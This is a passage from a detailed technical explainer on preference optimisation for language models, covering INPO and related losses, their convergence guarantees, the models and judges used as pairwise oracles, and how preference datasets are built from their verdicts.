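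Most of the replacement loss in this example is noise. The loss is 2.5², or 6.25, before training and still 5.77 at its minimum. The ideal loss falls by the same amount, from 0.48 to 0, so here a drop of only 8% in the replacement loss means the update is complete.

### Finite data and missing responses

The proof concerns averages over infinitely many pairs and verdicts. With a finite dataset, the policy that minimizes the replacement loss can differ noticeably from the correct one. If each of the three pairs in the example gets 25 comparisons, the fitted shift between B and C has a standard error of about 0.37, which is larger than the true shift of 0.33. The fit would put C ahead of B in roughly one dataset in six.

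In real training, an oracle rarely compares the same two responses 25 times. The language model has to generalise from verdicts on many prompts, and the proof doesn't describe how well it does this. Zhang and colleagues left the analysis of finite samples to future work. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) provides one for a risk-adjusted version of the IPO loss. It relies on a limit on how sharply the loss can change with the policy, which is inversely proportional to the smallest probability of any response. Long texts have tiny probabilities, so the limit is very large and the result gives little practical reassurance for language models.

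Some responses may never appear in the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs a case with three possible responses, of which the reference policy produces only two. The IPO loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two and leaves the third unconstrained. A policy could give the third response a 99% probability and still have the lowest possible loss, even with unlimited data.

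In theory, INPO excludes this case by allowing only policies that can write the same responses as π_ref. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so that condition is easy to meet, but a few sampled pairs for each prompt still miss nearly everything the model could write. Sampling from the current policy in every round helps. If a bad response that the data missed becomes more likely, it will start to appear in new pairs and the oracle can pick the other response, which can't happen with a fixed dataset.

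### Convergence and the size of the step

The guarantees that INPO approaches the Nash policy also require that, for some number B, no policy during training makes any response more than e^B times more or less probable than π_ref does. If B is 10, this factor is about 22,000.

Under this assumption, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the policies over T rounds approaches the Nash policy of the penalised game at a rate of 1/√T. For the latest policy, they bound its KL divergence from the Nash policy one round at a time:

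next divergence ≤ (1 − β/η) × current divergence + 8C²/η²

where C is the larger of Bβ and 1. The first term shrinks the divergence every round and the second adds an error. To get the 1/T rate for the latest policy, η has to increase from round to round, so that the steps become smaller and the added error fades.

The experiments used very different settings. Zhang and colleagues tried five fixed values of η between 0.002 and 0.1, chose 0.005, and set β to a third of that. With these values, the bound is two thirds of the current divergence plus at least 320,000, so it gives no useful limit. The benchmarks suggest that the models still improved, but the convergence theorem doesn't explain why.

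An η of 0.005 also makes the target 1/(2η) equal to 100. To reach it, the winner's odds against the loser would have to rise by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. In long responses, small changes per token can produce this factor, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If both responses had 400 tokens, it would be enough to make each token of the winner about 13% more probable and each token of the loser about 12% less probable.

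The exact update at this setting is still close to a best reply. In the three-response example without a reference term, it would make A about 10¹⁴ times as probable as B after one round. In theory, steps should be small to avoid such jumps. In practice, the learning rate and the amount of training probably limit how far the policy moves. While a pair's shift is far below the target, its pull on the policy barely depends on that shift, and is only 10% weaker at a shift of 10 than at 0. The loss then mostly raises winners and lowers losers with equal force, which on average favours responses with above-average win rates.

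### The likelihood-gap objection

Wu and colleagues object that pairwise losses control only the gap between the winner and the loser. Suppose that each has a probability of 1% and the target is to make the winner ten times as likely as the loser. The policy can raise the winner to 10% or lower the loser to 0.1%. It can also lower both, the winner to 0.1% and the loser to 0.01%, in which case most of the lost probability goes to responses that the oracle never compared. All three outcomes have zero loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) similarly argues that IPO keeps the ratio between two responses' probabilities close to the reference policy's ratio, but doesn't keep each probability close to its original value.

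Wu and colleagues cite a finding by Pal and colleagues that DPO lowered the probability of losers while barely changing that of winners. SPPO gives each response its own target instead of relying on the gap between winner and loser. When there is a single pair and the verdict is certain, SPPO aims to raise the winner's log-probability by 1/(2η) and lower the loser's by the same amount. Wu and colleagues argue that this matters most when pairs are scarce, such as when each prompt has only one.

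The objection no longer applies when there are enough pairs. Once the gaps between all responses are correct, they determine the probabilities, because the probabilities must add up to 1. INPO's proof that the minimum is unique relies on this fact. The objection therefore concerns finite data and imperfect training, not the loss itself. But Wu and colleagues are right that those are the normal conditions, because a language model could write an enormous number of responses and a training set contains only a handful for each prompt.

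A fall in the winner's probability isn't always a mistake, either. In the worked example, B beats C 70% of the time, yet the correct update lowers B's probability from 0.333 to 0.249 because B does badly against A. Given just one B–C pair that B won, SPPO's targets would raise it. SPPO sets a separate target for each response's probability, but these targets are only approximate because it replaces the total Z_t(x) with a constant. In the pairwise loss, Z_t(x) cancels, so the targets are exact, though they set only the gaps between responses.

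Raising the probability of winners is also not enough to show that a model has improved. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) investigate the opposite risk, that training with DPO and IPO pushes likelihoods too far. A full test of the objection would have to track the quality of the model's responses as well as the probabilities of the winners and losers in its training pairs.

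### Later methods that need only the winner

Online IPO, which Calandriello and colleagues introduced before INPO, keeps the IPO loss but takes both responses from the policy in training. The dataset therefore changes as the policy learns. At the solution, the policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/β)

with π on both sides. This makes it the best reply to itself, so it is the Nash policy of the penalised game. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average online IPO update points in the same direction as self-play in that game, in which the policy improves its payoff against a copy of itself. They add that learning from both responses at once may make the updates less noisy.

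Online IPO is closely related to INPO. If η equals β, the current policy drops out of h_t and the INPO loss becomes the IPO loss on pairs from π_t. Fully minimising that loss in every round would move the policy to the best penalised reply to the last one, and such jumps can be unstable. Online IPO avoids them by taking a small step and then sampling again. However, Zhang and colleagues consider it unclear how well this process minimises the objective.

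Calandriello and colleagues propose another version, IPO-MD, which needs only the winner of each comparison but samples the responses from a mixture of the current and reference policies, as Nash-MD does. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* later adapted IPO-MD for safety training.

Replacing the squared loss with DPO's loss would change the solution. Calandriello and colleagues show that with two possible responses, online DPO and online IPO agree only if each response wins half the time. If A beats B 80% of the time, β is 1, and the reference policy produces both responses equally often, online DPO has a solution in which the policy produces A 80% of the time. In online IPO's solution, it produces A 57% of the time. Both methods use the same verdicts, but online IPO optimizes the win rate, while online DPO optimizes the Bradley–Terry reward.

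*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO), a method designed to reach the Nash policy in fewer rounds. ONPO assumes that the next round's win rates will resemble the current round's. It keeps a base policy and a playing policy. In each round, the playing policy generates the pairs and the oracle picks the winners. Fitting the base policy to these verdicts gives a new base policy, and fitting the new base policy to the same verdicts gives the next playing policy.

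In the running example with η = 0.2, the new base policy writes A 57% of the time. The next playing policy takes the same step twice and writes A 78% of the time. The following round starts from the base policy, so the extra step lasts only until new verdicts arrive. Both fits use the same squared loss with a fixed target. The equivalence proof still applies because the playing policy writes both responses and is also the opponent in the win rates.

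ONPO drops the KL penalty from the game and no longer needs the bounded-ratio assumption. A policy's distance from equilibrium is the most that one rival can gain against it plus the most that it can lose to another, both measured from an even score. For the average policy over T rounds, ONPO bounds this distance by 4√D/T, where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting policy. The ordinary update's bound is 4√D/√T. If D were 100, ONPO's bound would fall below 1, the largest possible distance, after 40 rounds, while the ordinary update's would take 1,600. The algorithm still outputs its last policy, which this guarantee doesn't cover.

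*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MNPO, which replaces the single opponent with a group. In one version, the opponents are the policies from earlier rounds, and the loss measures how far the policy has shifted from a weighted blend of them. The basic loss uses only winners and losers, but a variant adds reward gaps back to the target. In the experiments, reward models picked the winners, so the results don't test MNPO with a pairwise oracle.

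The justification for winner-only training is weaker for MNPO. Verdicts on pairs from the current policy reflect win rates against that policy, which generally differ from win rates against a group of older policies. The proof for INPO therefore applies to MNPO only when all the opponents are copies of the current policy. The target also seems to have the wrong scale. A larger η means a larger step in MNPO's update, so the target should be η/2, as in ONPO, but the published loss has 1/(2η). Retuning η could compensate for this difference. Another version of MNPO gives each player its own oracle, to represent evaluators with different standards, but the paper gives no guarantee that this version converges to a Nash equilibrium.

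## People, comparison models and prompted judges as oracles

How good the final policy is depends on who or what gives the verdicts, because none of the convergence proofs requires the oracle's preferences to match what people want. In experiments, researchers usually use a trained model as the oracle. If a policy reached equilibrium in the SPPO experiments, for example, no other policy would beat it according to PairRM, but people could still prefer another policy's responses.

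### Human annotators

A human annotator reads the prompt, the two responses and a set of instructions that define "better". Changing the instructions can reverse the annotator's choice. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A clear answer to a dangerous question could therefore win a training comparison but lose the same comparison in the final evaluations.

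Annotators often rank more than two responses at once. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four gives 6 preference pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so annotators read much less than they would if they judged each pair separately. But a ranking can't contain a cycle, even if the same person's separate judgments would have.

HelpSteer3, a public dataset of more than 40,000 human comparisons, records the strength of each preference, from "slightly better" to "much better". Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, trained a judge on this dataset and found that leaving out the weakest preferences raised its average accuracy on two benchmarks by 2.2 percentage points. They suspect that weak preferences mostly add noise, which may be right for benchmarks whose pairs have a clear winner. But training only on clear-cut pairs gives a judge little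 training in recognising pairs that split annotators evenly.

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair, two of them chosen at random would agree 73% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. If they were unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would agree 75% of the time. An oracle that always picked the majority's choice would match a single annotator 84% of the time in the first case but only 75% in the second. An automatic judge that agrees with individual people 75% of the time could be close to the highest agreement possible or about nine points below it.

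The main drawback of human annotators is how long they take. At one minute each, the 200,000 comparisons in a single round of SPPO would take about 3,300 hours.

### Comparison models

PairRM grew out of *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), a system for combining several language models that aimed to pick the best of 11 models' answers to each prompt. *LLM-Blender* argued that good answers often differ only slightly, and that a model scoring one answer at a time can miss such differences. Its ranker, PairRanker, therefore reads two answers at a time.

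The comparison model takes a single sequence containing the prompt, the first response and the second response, with a special marker before each. The model is a transformer, so its attention mechanism can relate any part of the sequence to any other, such as a claim in one response to a contradictory claim in the other. Its final layer produces a list of numbers for each marker, which represents the text that follows it. A small network combines the prompt's numbers with the first response's to produce a score, then does the same for the second response. The difference between the scores measures the model's confidence that the first response is better. Each score depends on both responses, so the same response can get a different score when paired with a different one.

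PairRanker's verdict can depend on the order of the responses, so Jiang and colleagues shuffled them during training. They found that five randomly chosen pairs per prompt were enough for decent results. The loss printed in their paper includes only the winner's score. A model could minimise it by giving every response a high score, so the training code presumably pushes the loser's score down as well.

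PairRanker's training labels came from automatic metrics that compare a response with a reference answer, so it learned to recognise similarity to the reference rather than human preference. PairRM, which dates from November 2023 (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2024, *llm-blender 0.0.2*), uses preference data instead. LLM-Blender's model card for PairRM lists six datasets covering summaries, answers to questions and chatbot conversations. The card describes the data as human preferences, but GPT-4 produced the ratings in at least one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so PairRM partly imitates another model's judgement.

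PairRM is small, so it takes little compute to run. It accepts up to 1,224 tokens of prompt and 412 tokens (roughly 300 English words) of each response. Longer responses have to be cut, so it could not distinguish two long essays that differ only in their conclusions.

In LLM-Blender's tests, PairRM agreed with human verdicts on answers to MT-Bench, a set of benchmark questions, 59% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4 and 34% for random guessing. The figure for random guessing suggests that a tie counted as a third possible answer. A tutorial on CoCalc repeats the better-known claim that GPT-4 matches human evaluations more than 80% of the time. That figure is probably higher because it leaves out ties, which makes the task easier.

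The RLHFlow research group built a larger comparison model by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on preference pairs. The model card on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, credits Google's SLiC-HF paper with the design. The input is ordinary text with headings for the conversation, response A and response B. The verdict comes from the model's prediction of the next token. A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit. The software ignores every logit except those for "A" and "B", and calculates

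P(A wins) = exp(logit_A) / (exp(logit_A) + exp(logit_B))

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, but each logit depends on both responses, so the model's preferences can form a cycle.

The sample code runs each comparison in both orders and averages the results. Suppose a response comes first, as A, and the logits are 3 for A and 1 for B, so its probability of winning is 0.88. When it comes second, as B, the logits are 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, so its probability is 0.40. The average is 0.64 and the response wins, although it would have lost in the second order alone. Averaging also guarantees that P(y ≻ y′) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y), as the theory requires, but it doubles the computation.

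On the benchmark RewardBench, the RLHFlow model picked the correct response in 98.6% of ordinary chat comparisons but only 65.8% of difficult ones.

### Prompted LLM judges

A general-purpose language model can act as an oracle without further training. The developer writes a prompt that contains the user's question, the two responses, the criteria for judging them and the answer format. Jiang and colleagues used ChatGPT this way to compare all 55 pairs among 11 responses to each of 5,000 test prompts, for a total of 275,000 queries. They allowed ties and called the results "oracle" comparisons. On a different test set in PairRM's model card, ChatGPT matched the reference verdicts only 42.7% of the time, compared with 59.1% for PairRM and 61.9% for GPT-4.

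A developer could instead ask the judge to score each response out of 100. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues that such scores are often unreliable because small gaps are hard to interpret and the scale can vary between prompts or judges. Asking only for a winner discards the size of the gap, which is reasonable when that size means little.

The fastest judges answer with a single token, such as "1" or "2". Nearly all of the computation then goes into reading the input, and the software can use the probabilities of the two labels as it does with the RLHFlow model. Other judges write an analysis before they choose, which may take hundreds of tokens. Song and colleagues measured the benefit with an 8-billion-parameter judge that scores responses one at a time. It averaged 74.0% on two benchmarks when trained to write a critique before the score, and 71.6% when trained to give only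 the score.

Software then has to extract the verdict from the analysis. Code from the company SB Intuitions uses the last number in the text. A 1 or 2 indicates the winner, a 3 means a draw, and an answer without a usable number also counts as a draw. If a judge ended with "Response 1 is better for 3 reasons", this code would record a draw.

Reasoning also makes the label probabilities less informative. The analysis a judge writes before the label usually determines the label, so its probability is close to 0 or 1 even for pairs that are difficult for the judge. Sampling several analyses and counting how many favour each response gives a better estimate, but takes several times as much compute.

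### Written principles and AI feedback

Developers can change the oracle's preferences directly by editing the criteria in the prompt. Anthropic based a training method on this in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). For each comparison, the software drew one of 16 written principles at random, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response. A language model received the conversation, the principle and two responses labelled (A) and (B), and the probabilities it assigned to the two labels became the training target. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

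The researchers also had the judge reason before choosing, but this produced probabilities that were too extreme. They got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. They then trained a reward model on the labels, as in ordinary RLHF.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) became the general name for this approach. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared it with human feedback on text summarisation. They prompted the judge with instructions, sometimes adding worked examples, and averaged its label probabilities over both orders of each pair of summaries. People preferred the summaries from AI feedback to those from supervised fine-tuning 71% of the time. Summaries from human feedback were preferred to the same baseline 73% of the time, and the difference between the two methods wasn't statistically significant. The experiment shows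 that AI labels can work well when the judge largely shares people's preferences, which is easier to arrange for summaries than for expert advice.

Later methods query the judge during training. In one of them, online AI feedback, changing the judge's instructions was an easy way to control its feedback, according to the abstract in Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer* documentation. With human annotators, the same change would require new instructions and a new round of labelling.

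### Judges trained to reason

A prompted judge reasons the way its original training taught it to. Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train judges, including J1, RM-R1 and RRM, to reason towards correct verdicts. RM-R1 and RRM train on labelled preference pairs. For each pair, the judge writes its reasoning, names a winner and receives a reward if the winner matches the label.

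A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose a judge writes four analyses of one pair and picks the right response in three of them. With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.75. Training makes the three correct analyses more likely and the wrong one less likely. If all four are correct, every reward equals the average and the judge learns nothing from the pair, so easy pairs soon stop contributing to training.

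The judge's reward depends only on its verdict. A judge that guesses at random will be right half the time, and training reinforces the reasoning that came before each lucky guess. Over many pairs the effect of lucky guesses averages out, but the reasoning can still be wrong in ways that rarely affect the verdict.

The published judges were trained on very different amounts of data. Song and colleagues list 22,000 examples for J1, 73,000 for RM-R1 and 420,000 for RRM. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, the 32-billion-parameter versions score 71.4%, 78.4% and 76.0% respectively. The ranking doesn't follow the amount of training data, though the judges also start from different models. With 350 pairs, each score has a standard error of more than 2 percentage points, so the difference between RM-R1 and RRM could easily be due to chance.

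Developers soon built reasoning judges for particular tasks. THU-KEG's *PairJudge-RM* (2025) compares two solutions to a mathematics problem step by step and finds the best of a larger set through a knockout tournament. SUSTech-NLP's *UniRRM-8B* (2026) supports 103 languages and writes its own criteria for each prompt. It can compare two responses, rank a list or score a single response, so it can serve as either a pairwise oracle or a reward model.

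The judge in *IRPM* learns from pairs but scores responses one at a time. For each preference pair, it writes four critiques of the winner and four of the loser, each ending in a score. Suppose the winner's scores are 7, 8, 5 and 8 (average 7) and the loser's are 6, 4, 7 and 5 (average 5.5). In the simplest version, a critique of the winner gets +1 if its score is above the loser's average and −1 otherwise, so the critiques that gave 7, 8 and 8 get +1 and the one that gave 5 gets −1. A critique of the loser gets +1 only if its score is below the winner's average, so the one that gave 7 gets −1.

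Song and colleagues also checked whether the critiques supported the scores. They gave GPT-5 only the critiques and asked it to guess the scores. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the real scores, which shows that the critiques and scores are consistent with each other, but not that the scores are right.

### Reward models as oracles

A reward model can also answer pairwise queries. The response with the higher score wins, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability if a method needs one. A training loss that takes only the winner and loser works the same way however the winner was chosen. The important difference is therefore between models that read both responses together and models that score each response separately.

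If a judge gives each response its own fixed score, its preferences can't form a cycle, but they can include ties, especially if the scores are whole numbers. In Song and colleagues' tests, 8.2% of pairs tied when the judge scored each response once. Averaging two scores per response cut this to 2.3%, and averaging eight cut it to 0.47%.

Separate scoring needs far fewer calls to the judge when a prompt has many responses, because the software can reuse each score in every comparison:

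| Method for 8 responses | Calls to the judge |
|---|---|
| Compare all pairs, in both orders | 56 |
| Compare all pairs, in one order | 28 |
| Compare the best so far with each new response, in both orders | 14 |
| Score each response once | 8 |

The third method finds only a winner, and it can miss the best response if the judge makes one mistake or its preferences form a cycle.

Reinforcement learning usually needs a reward for every response, so picking a winner isn't enough. RRM compares each of 8 responses with 4 others, making 32 comparisons per prompt, while Song and colleagues' judge needs 8 evaluations. In their training runs, it took 210 seconds per step, compared with 560 for RM-R1. The judge took 22 hours longer to train but saved 61 hours of reinforcement learning. A conventional reward model was faster than both because it outputs a number without writing a critique.

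### Models that judge their own outputs

The model in training can also be its own judge. In one experiment in *RLAIF*, the judge was the same model that the policy started from, and the policy still improved.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a model judge its own responses over repeated rounds of training. The model, a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, wrote four responses to each prompt and scored each out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair, and the model trained on these pairs with DPO. The improved model then wrote and judged the next set. The judge scored each response separately, although the training data consisted of winners and losers.

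The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% after the first stage to 20.4% after two rounds of self-judging. It also became a slightly better judge, with its agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% to 81.7%. Over the same rounds, its responses more than doubled in length. Since AlpacaEval's judge tends to favour longer answers, part of the gain in win rate may not reflect better quality.

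DPO allows a form of self-judging that takes less compute, because the policy's implied rewards can rank two responses without the model generating any text. The ranking requires only the responses' probabilities under the policy and the reference policy.

In both forms, the model can reward its own errors. If it has learned that an unsafe drug is safe, for example, it can write that claim and then reward it. Repeating the process adds no outside information that could correct the error. A separate judge can make the same error, but it doesn't automatically inherit the policy's mistakes.

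### The judge interface in TRL

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models after their initial pretraining, gives these oracles a common interface. A pairwise judge takes a list of prompts and two responses to each:

```python
from trl.experimental.judges import PairRMJudge

judge = PairRMJudge()
verdicts = judge.judge(
    prompts=["Name a prime number."],
    completions=[["9", "7"]],
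)
```

Hugging Face's *Judges* documentation defines the verdict as the position of the better response, counting from 0, so the result is `[1]` if PairRM picks the second response. A win for the first response is therefore 0 in TRL but z = 1 in the theory.

A result of −1 means that the judge failed, for example because a language model gave an invalid answer. The training code has to handle these failures. In Python, index −1 refers to the last item in a list, so code that uses the verdict to look up the winner would record every failure as a win for the second response. NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.judge* module saves failed queries separately and leaves them out of the overall results. This avoids false verdicts, but it can still skew the results if the judge fails more often on certain responses, such as very long ones.

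With `return_scores=True`, PairRM can also return the probability that the first response wins, which SPPO can use in its win-rate estimates. By default, the judge shuffles the two responses before comparing them. Over many pairs this evens out any preference for the first or second position, but a single verdict can still depend on the order.

TRL also includes judges that send the comparison to a language model on Hugging Face or OpenAI. These judges limit the answer to one token, so a reasoning judge such as RM-R1 needs its own class with a `judge` method. The Online DPO trainer accepts either a judge or a reward function, but not both, and switching between them takes a few lines of code.

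The judges have been in TRL's experimental module since version 1.0, released in March 2026. Hugging Face's *Experimental* documentation warns that anything in this module may change or disappear in any release. The library has since reached version 1.10.0, according to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, so a project that relies on a judge should pin its TRL version. In Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the developers write that the judges' common interface didn't match how people evaluated responses, "was never really used" and survives mostly as legacy code. They think separate implementations of each judge would have served users better.

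## Building a preference dataset from verdicts

The developer decides which prompts to use, which responses the oracle compares and which verdicts to keep, and these choices also affect what the policy learns. One round of data collection and training goes like this:

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Decide which responses to compare, and query the oracle.
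4. Record the result as a preference pair: the prompt, the winner and the loser.
5. Remove unusable pairs.
6. Train the policy on the rest, then start again with the new policy.

The prompts don't need existing answers. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took prompts from published preference datasets and ignored the accompanying responses.

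The samples have to differ, or the oracle has nothing to choose between. Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely tokens slightly more likely. For example, it changes token probabilities of 80% and 20% to about 82% and 18%. The responses therefore come from a slightly sharper distribution than the policy, a small departure from the theory. Removing pairs of identical responses is harmless, because their loss doesn't depend on the policy.

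### One verdict at every training step

Guo and colleagues call their method online AI feedback (OAIF). At each step, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, an LLM judge picks the better one, and the policy takes one small training step on that pair. The method works with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss. The SLiC loss falls to zero once the winner is far enough ahead of the loser.

The policy's parameters determine both the loss on a pair and which responses the policy writes. When OAIF calculates the update, it ignores the parameters' effect on what the policy writes and treats the two responses and the verdict as fixed data.

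OAIF is meant to correct a mismatch in ordinary DPO. A fixed dataset often contains responses from other models, and even responses from the starting policy become outdated as the policy changes during training. A reward model can label fresh responses, but its own training pairs become outdated in the same way.

On a summarisation task, the win rate of ordinary DPO against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while that of online DPO kept rising. When human raters compared the best version of each, they preferred online DPO 64% of the time and ordinary DPO 8% of the time, and the rest were ties. Online DPO also won by 59% to 20% on a helpfulness task and 60% to 4% on a harmlessness task. However, ordinary DPO learned from human preferences and online DPO from the verdicts of PaLM 2 Large, so the experiment changed both who labelled the responses and when they were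 labelled.

Hugging Face reports a similar advantage when a reward model picks the winners. With GPT-4 as the judge, summaries from its online DPO models beat human-written ones 54% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 80% at 6.9 billion, compared with 42% and 70% for ordinary DPO.

The judge has to compare responses throughout training. Guo and colleagues used 128 pairs per step, so by step 4,000, when online DPO overtook ordinary DPO, the judge had compared 512,000 pairs, each in both orders. But its feedback is easy to control. When Guo and colleagues prompted the judge to prefer shorter responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and quality stayed above that of the starting model.

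*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticizes OAIF for using losses designed for fixed datasets. In its alternative, the judge gives each response a numerical reward, and the model trains on all the samples, with more weight on the better ones. This method works only if the judge's scores are meaningful.

### Verdicts in batches

For INPO, Zhang and colleagues collected verdicts in three large batches, each with a new set of prompts, and trained the policy only after each batch was complete. Working in batches lets developers run sampling, judging and training separately and inspect the dataset before using it. It also suits slow oracles, such as human judges.

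| | OAIF | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that writes the responses | Changes at every step | Stays the same for a whole round |
| Responses per prompt | 2 | 8 in the experiments |
| Comparisons per prompt | 1, in both orders | 11 in the experiments |
| Oracle needed | Throughout training | Between training runs |

By the end of a round, the policy has moved away from the one that generated the pairs. For INPO, the old pairs remain the right ones until the next round begins, because the loss has a target that depends on win rates against a frozen copy of the policy from the start of the round. Online DPO keeps no such copy, so its pairs become less relevant as the policy changes.

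A batch can also reuse old data. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) splits an existing preference dataset into three parts, one for each round. For each prompt, the model writes one new response, a ranker orders it with the two existing responses, and the best and worst of the three become the new pair.

### A knockout for eight responses

With eight responses to a prompt, comparing every pair once takes 28 queries. Zhang and colleagues used a knockout tournament to find a likely best and worst response with 11:

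- Four first matches split the responses into four winners and four losers.
- The winners play three more matches, which leave one overall winner.
- The losers play three matches in which the loser goes through, which leave one overall loser.
- The overall winner plays the overall loser. The pair enters the dataset only if the overall winner wins again.

When K is a power of two, the first round takes K/2 matches, each of the two brackets takes K/2 − 1 more, and the final check adds one, for a total of 3K/2 − 1.

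| Responses | Knockout | Every pair once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 11 | 28 |
| 16 | 23 | 120 |
| 32 | 47 | 496 |

Using fewer comparisons makes the result more vulnerable to chance. Suppose the best of eight responses beats each of the others with probability 0.8. In a knockout, it has to win three matches in a row, which happens 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. If the oracle compared every pair instead, the best response would win 5.6 of its seven matches on average, while seven evenly matched rivals would average 3.2. It could therefore often lose one match and still come first.

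Running each query three times and taking the majority would raise the chance of winning a match to 90% and the chance of winning the tournament to 72%. This takes 33 queries, more than comparing every pair once. It helps only if the oracle's answers to the same query vary independently.

Missing the best response is usually a mild error, because the tournament still picks a response that won three matches. Recording the best response as the loser would be much worse. The best response would have to lose its first match and both matches in the losers' bracket, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. It would also have to lose the final check, so this error enters the dataset for about one prompt in 600.

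The check can discard evidence that preferences form a cycle, although INPO is meant to handle cycles. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, and a tournament of four responses opens with A against B and another copy of B against C. A then beats B in the winners' bracket, and C loses to B in the losers' bracket. The final check compares A with C, and C wins. This is the only verdict that reveals the cycle, but the check throws the pair away because of it.

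### Selected pairs and independent pairs

The best and worst of eight responses aren't the independent pair that INPO's proof requires, so training on them has a different solution.

Suppose a policy writes responses A and B half the time each, and A beats B with probability 0.6. Among independent pairs that contain both, A wins 60%. In a dataset built from a knockout of eight, A wins about 84% of the pairs that contain both. A is more likely to win each match, so As collect in the winners' bracket and Bs in the losers' bracket, and the final check removes more of the pairs that B would have won.

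The loss treats an 84% preference produced by selection the same as a real one, so training on selected pairs turns a weak preference into a strong one. With η = 0.2 and no reference term, training on independent pairs would raise A's share of responses from 50% to 62%, while training on the selected pairs would raise it to 84%.

Pairing the best response with the worst also rarely includes average responses. If A always beats B and C, B always beats C, and the policy writes all three equally often, 92% of best-against-worst pairs match A with C, and only 8% include B. If the two responses in each pair were sampled independently, B would be in two thirds of the pairs of different responses.

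Selecting pairs with a wide gap in quality still has advantages, because the verdict is less likely to be wrong and each training example carries a clearer signal. *TS-Align* (2024) argues that OAIF is at a disadvantage because it has only two responses to each prompt, while a reward model can score many and pick a pair with a large gap, which helps DPO. A developer who selects pairs may well get a better model for the same amount of training, but INPO's convergence theorem no longer applies to that model.

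### How the source of the pairs changes the policy

IPO's solution depends on which policy generated the pairs, even when the pairs are independent. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* examines how this dependence affects the ranking of responses and repeated rounds of training.

Suppose one response beats every other more than half the time. The paper proves that no single source of responses guarantees that this one gets the highest probability under every possible set of preferences, even if the reference policy gives all responses equal probability. For any given set of preferences, some source works, but finding it requires some knowledge of those preferences. The sources in the proof produce preferred responses more often, as a well-trained model tends to do.

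The choice of source doesn't change the order of the responses when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Bradley–Terry preferences always meet this condition. The running example doesn't, because A beats B 80% of the time but beats C only 60% of the time.

Even when the order is safe, the source affects how far apart the responses end up. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C slightly more than 99% of the time. Comparisons with C barely help distinguish A from B. If the source produces all three equally often, A's expected win rate is 0.135 higher than B's. If it produces C only 10% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B, the gap is 0.181, and IPO shifts the policy further towards A. As a policy improves and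 stops producing responses like C, the gaps between the remaining responses in the data therefore widen.

Over repeated rounds, this can lead to collapse, where the policy gives nearly all its probability to one response. If developers replace the reference policy with the latest policy after every round, A's advantage accumulates until the policy produces only A. A fixed reference policy prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come close if the KL penalty is weak.

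When preferences form a cycle, the policy may instead oscillate. The paper considers three responses, each of which beats the next with probability ½ + a. It proves that the policy keeps circling the solution without settling if

α² + λ²a²/(3β²) > 1

Here λ is the share of responses that come from the current policy, with the rest from a fixed source. The parameter α measures how closely the reference policy follows the current one, from 0 (fixed) to 1 (replaced every round). For the three annotators whose rankings form a cycle, each response beats the next one in two thirds of comparisons, so a = 1/6. With a fixed reference policy and all responses from the current policy, IPO oscillates when β is below about 0.096. The paper guarantees convergence when β is above about 0.144.

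INPO's exact update has the same form, with α = 1 − β/η and η in place of β. At Zhang and colleagues' settings, the left side is about 370, so exact updates would oscillate on this cycle. Three rounds of incomplete training may be too few for the oscillation to appear.

The paper tested its predictions on preferences built from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, with 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Relying more on the current policy, or taking larger steps, led to stronger oscillation in the cyclic cases and less varied policies in the transitive ones. These were simulations with four responses per prompt and no language-model training. The cycles were also partly artificial, because each comparison used a randomly chosen criterion, so different pairs could be judged on different qualities. The theory still supports including some pairs from a fixed source, taking smaller steps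 and keeping a fixed reference policy in long training runs.

### Searching for responses the policy rarely writes

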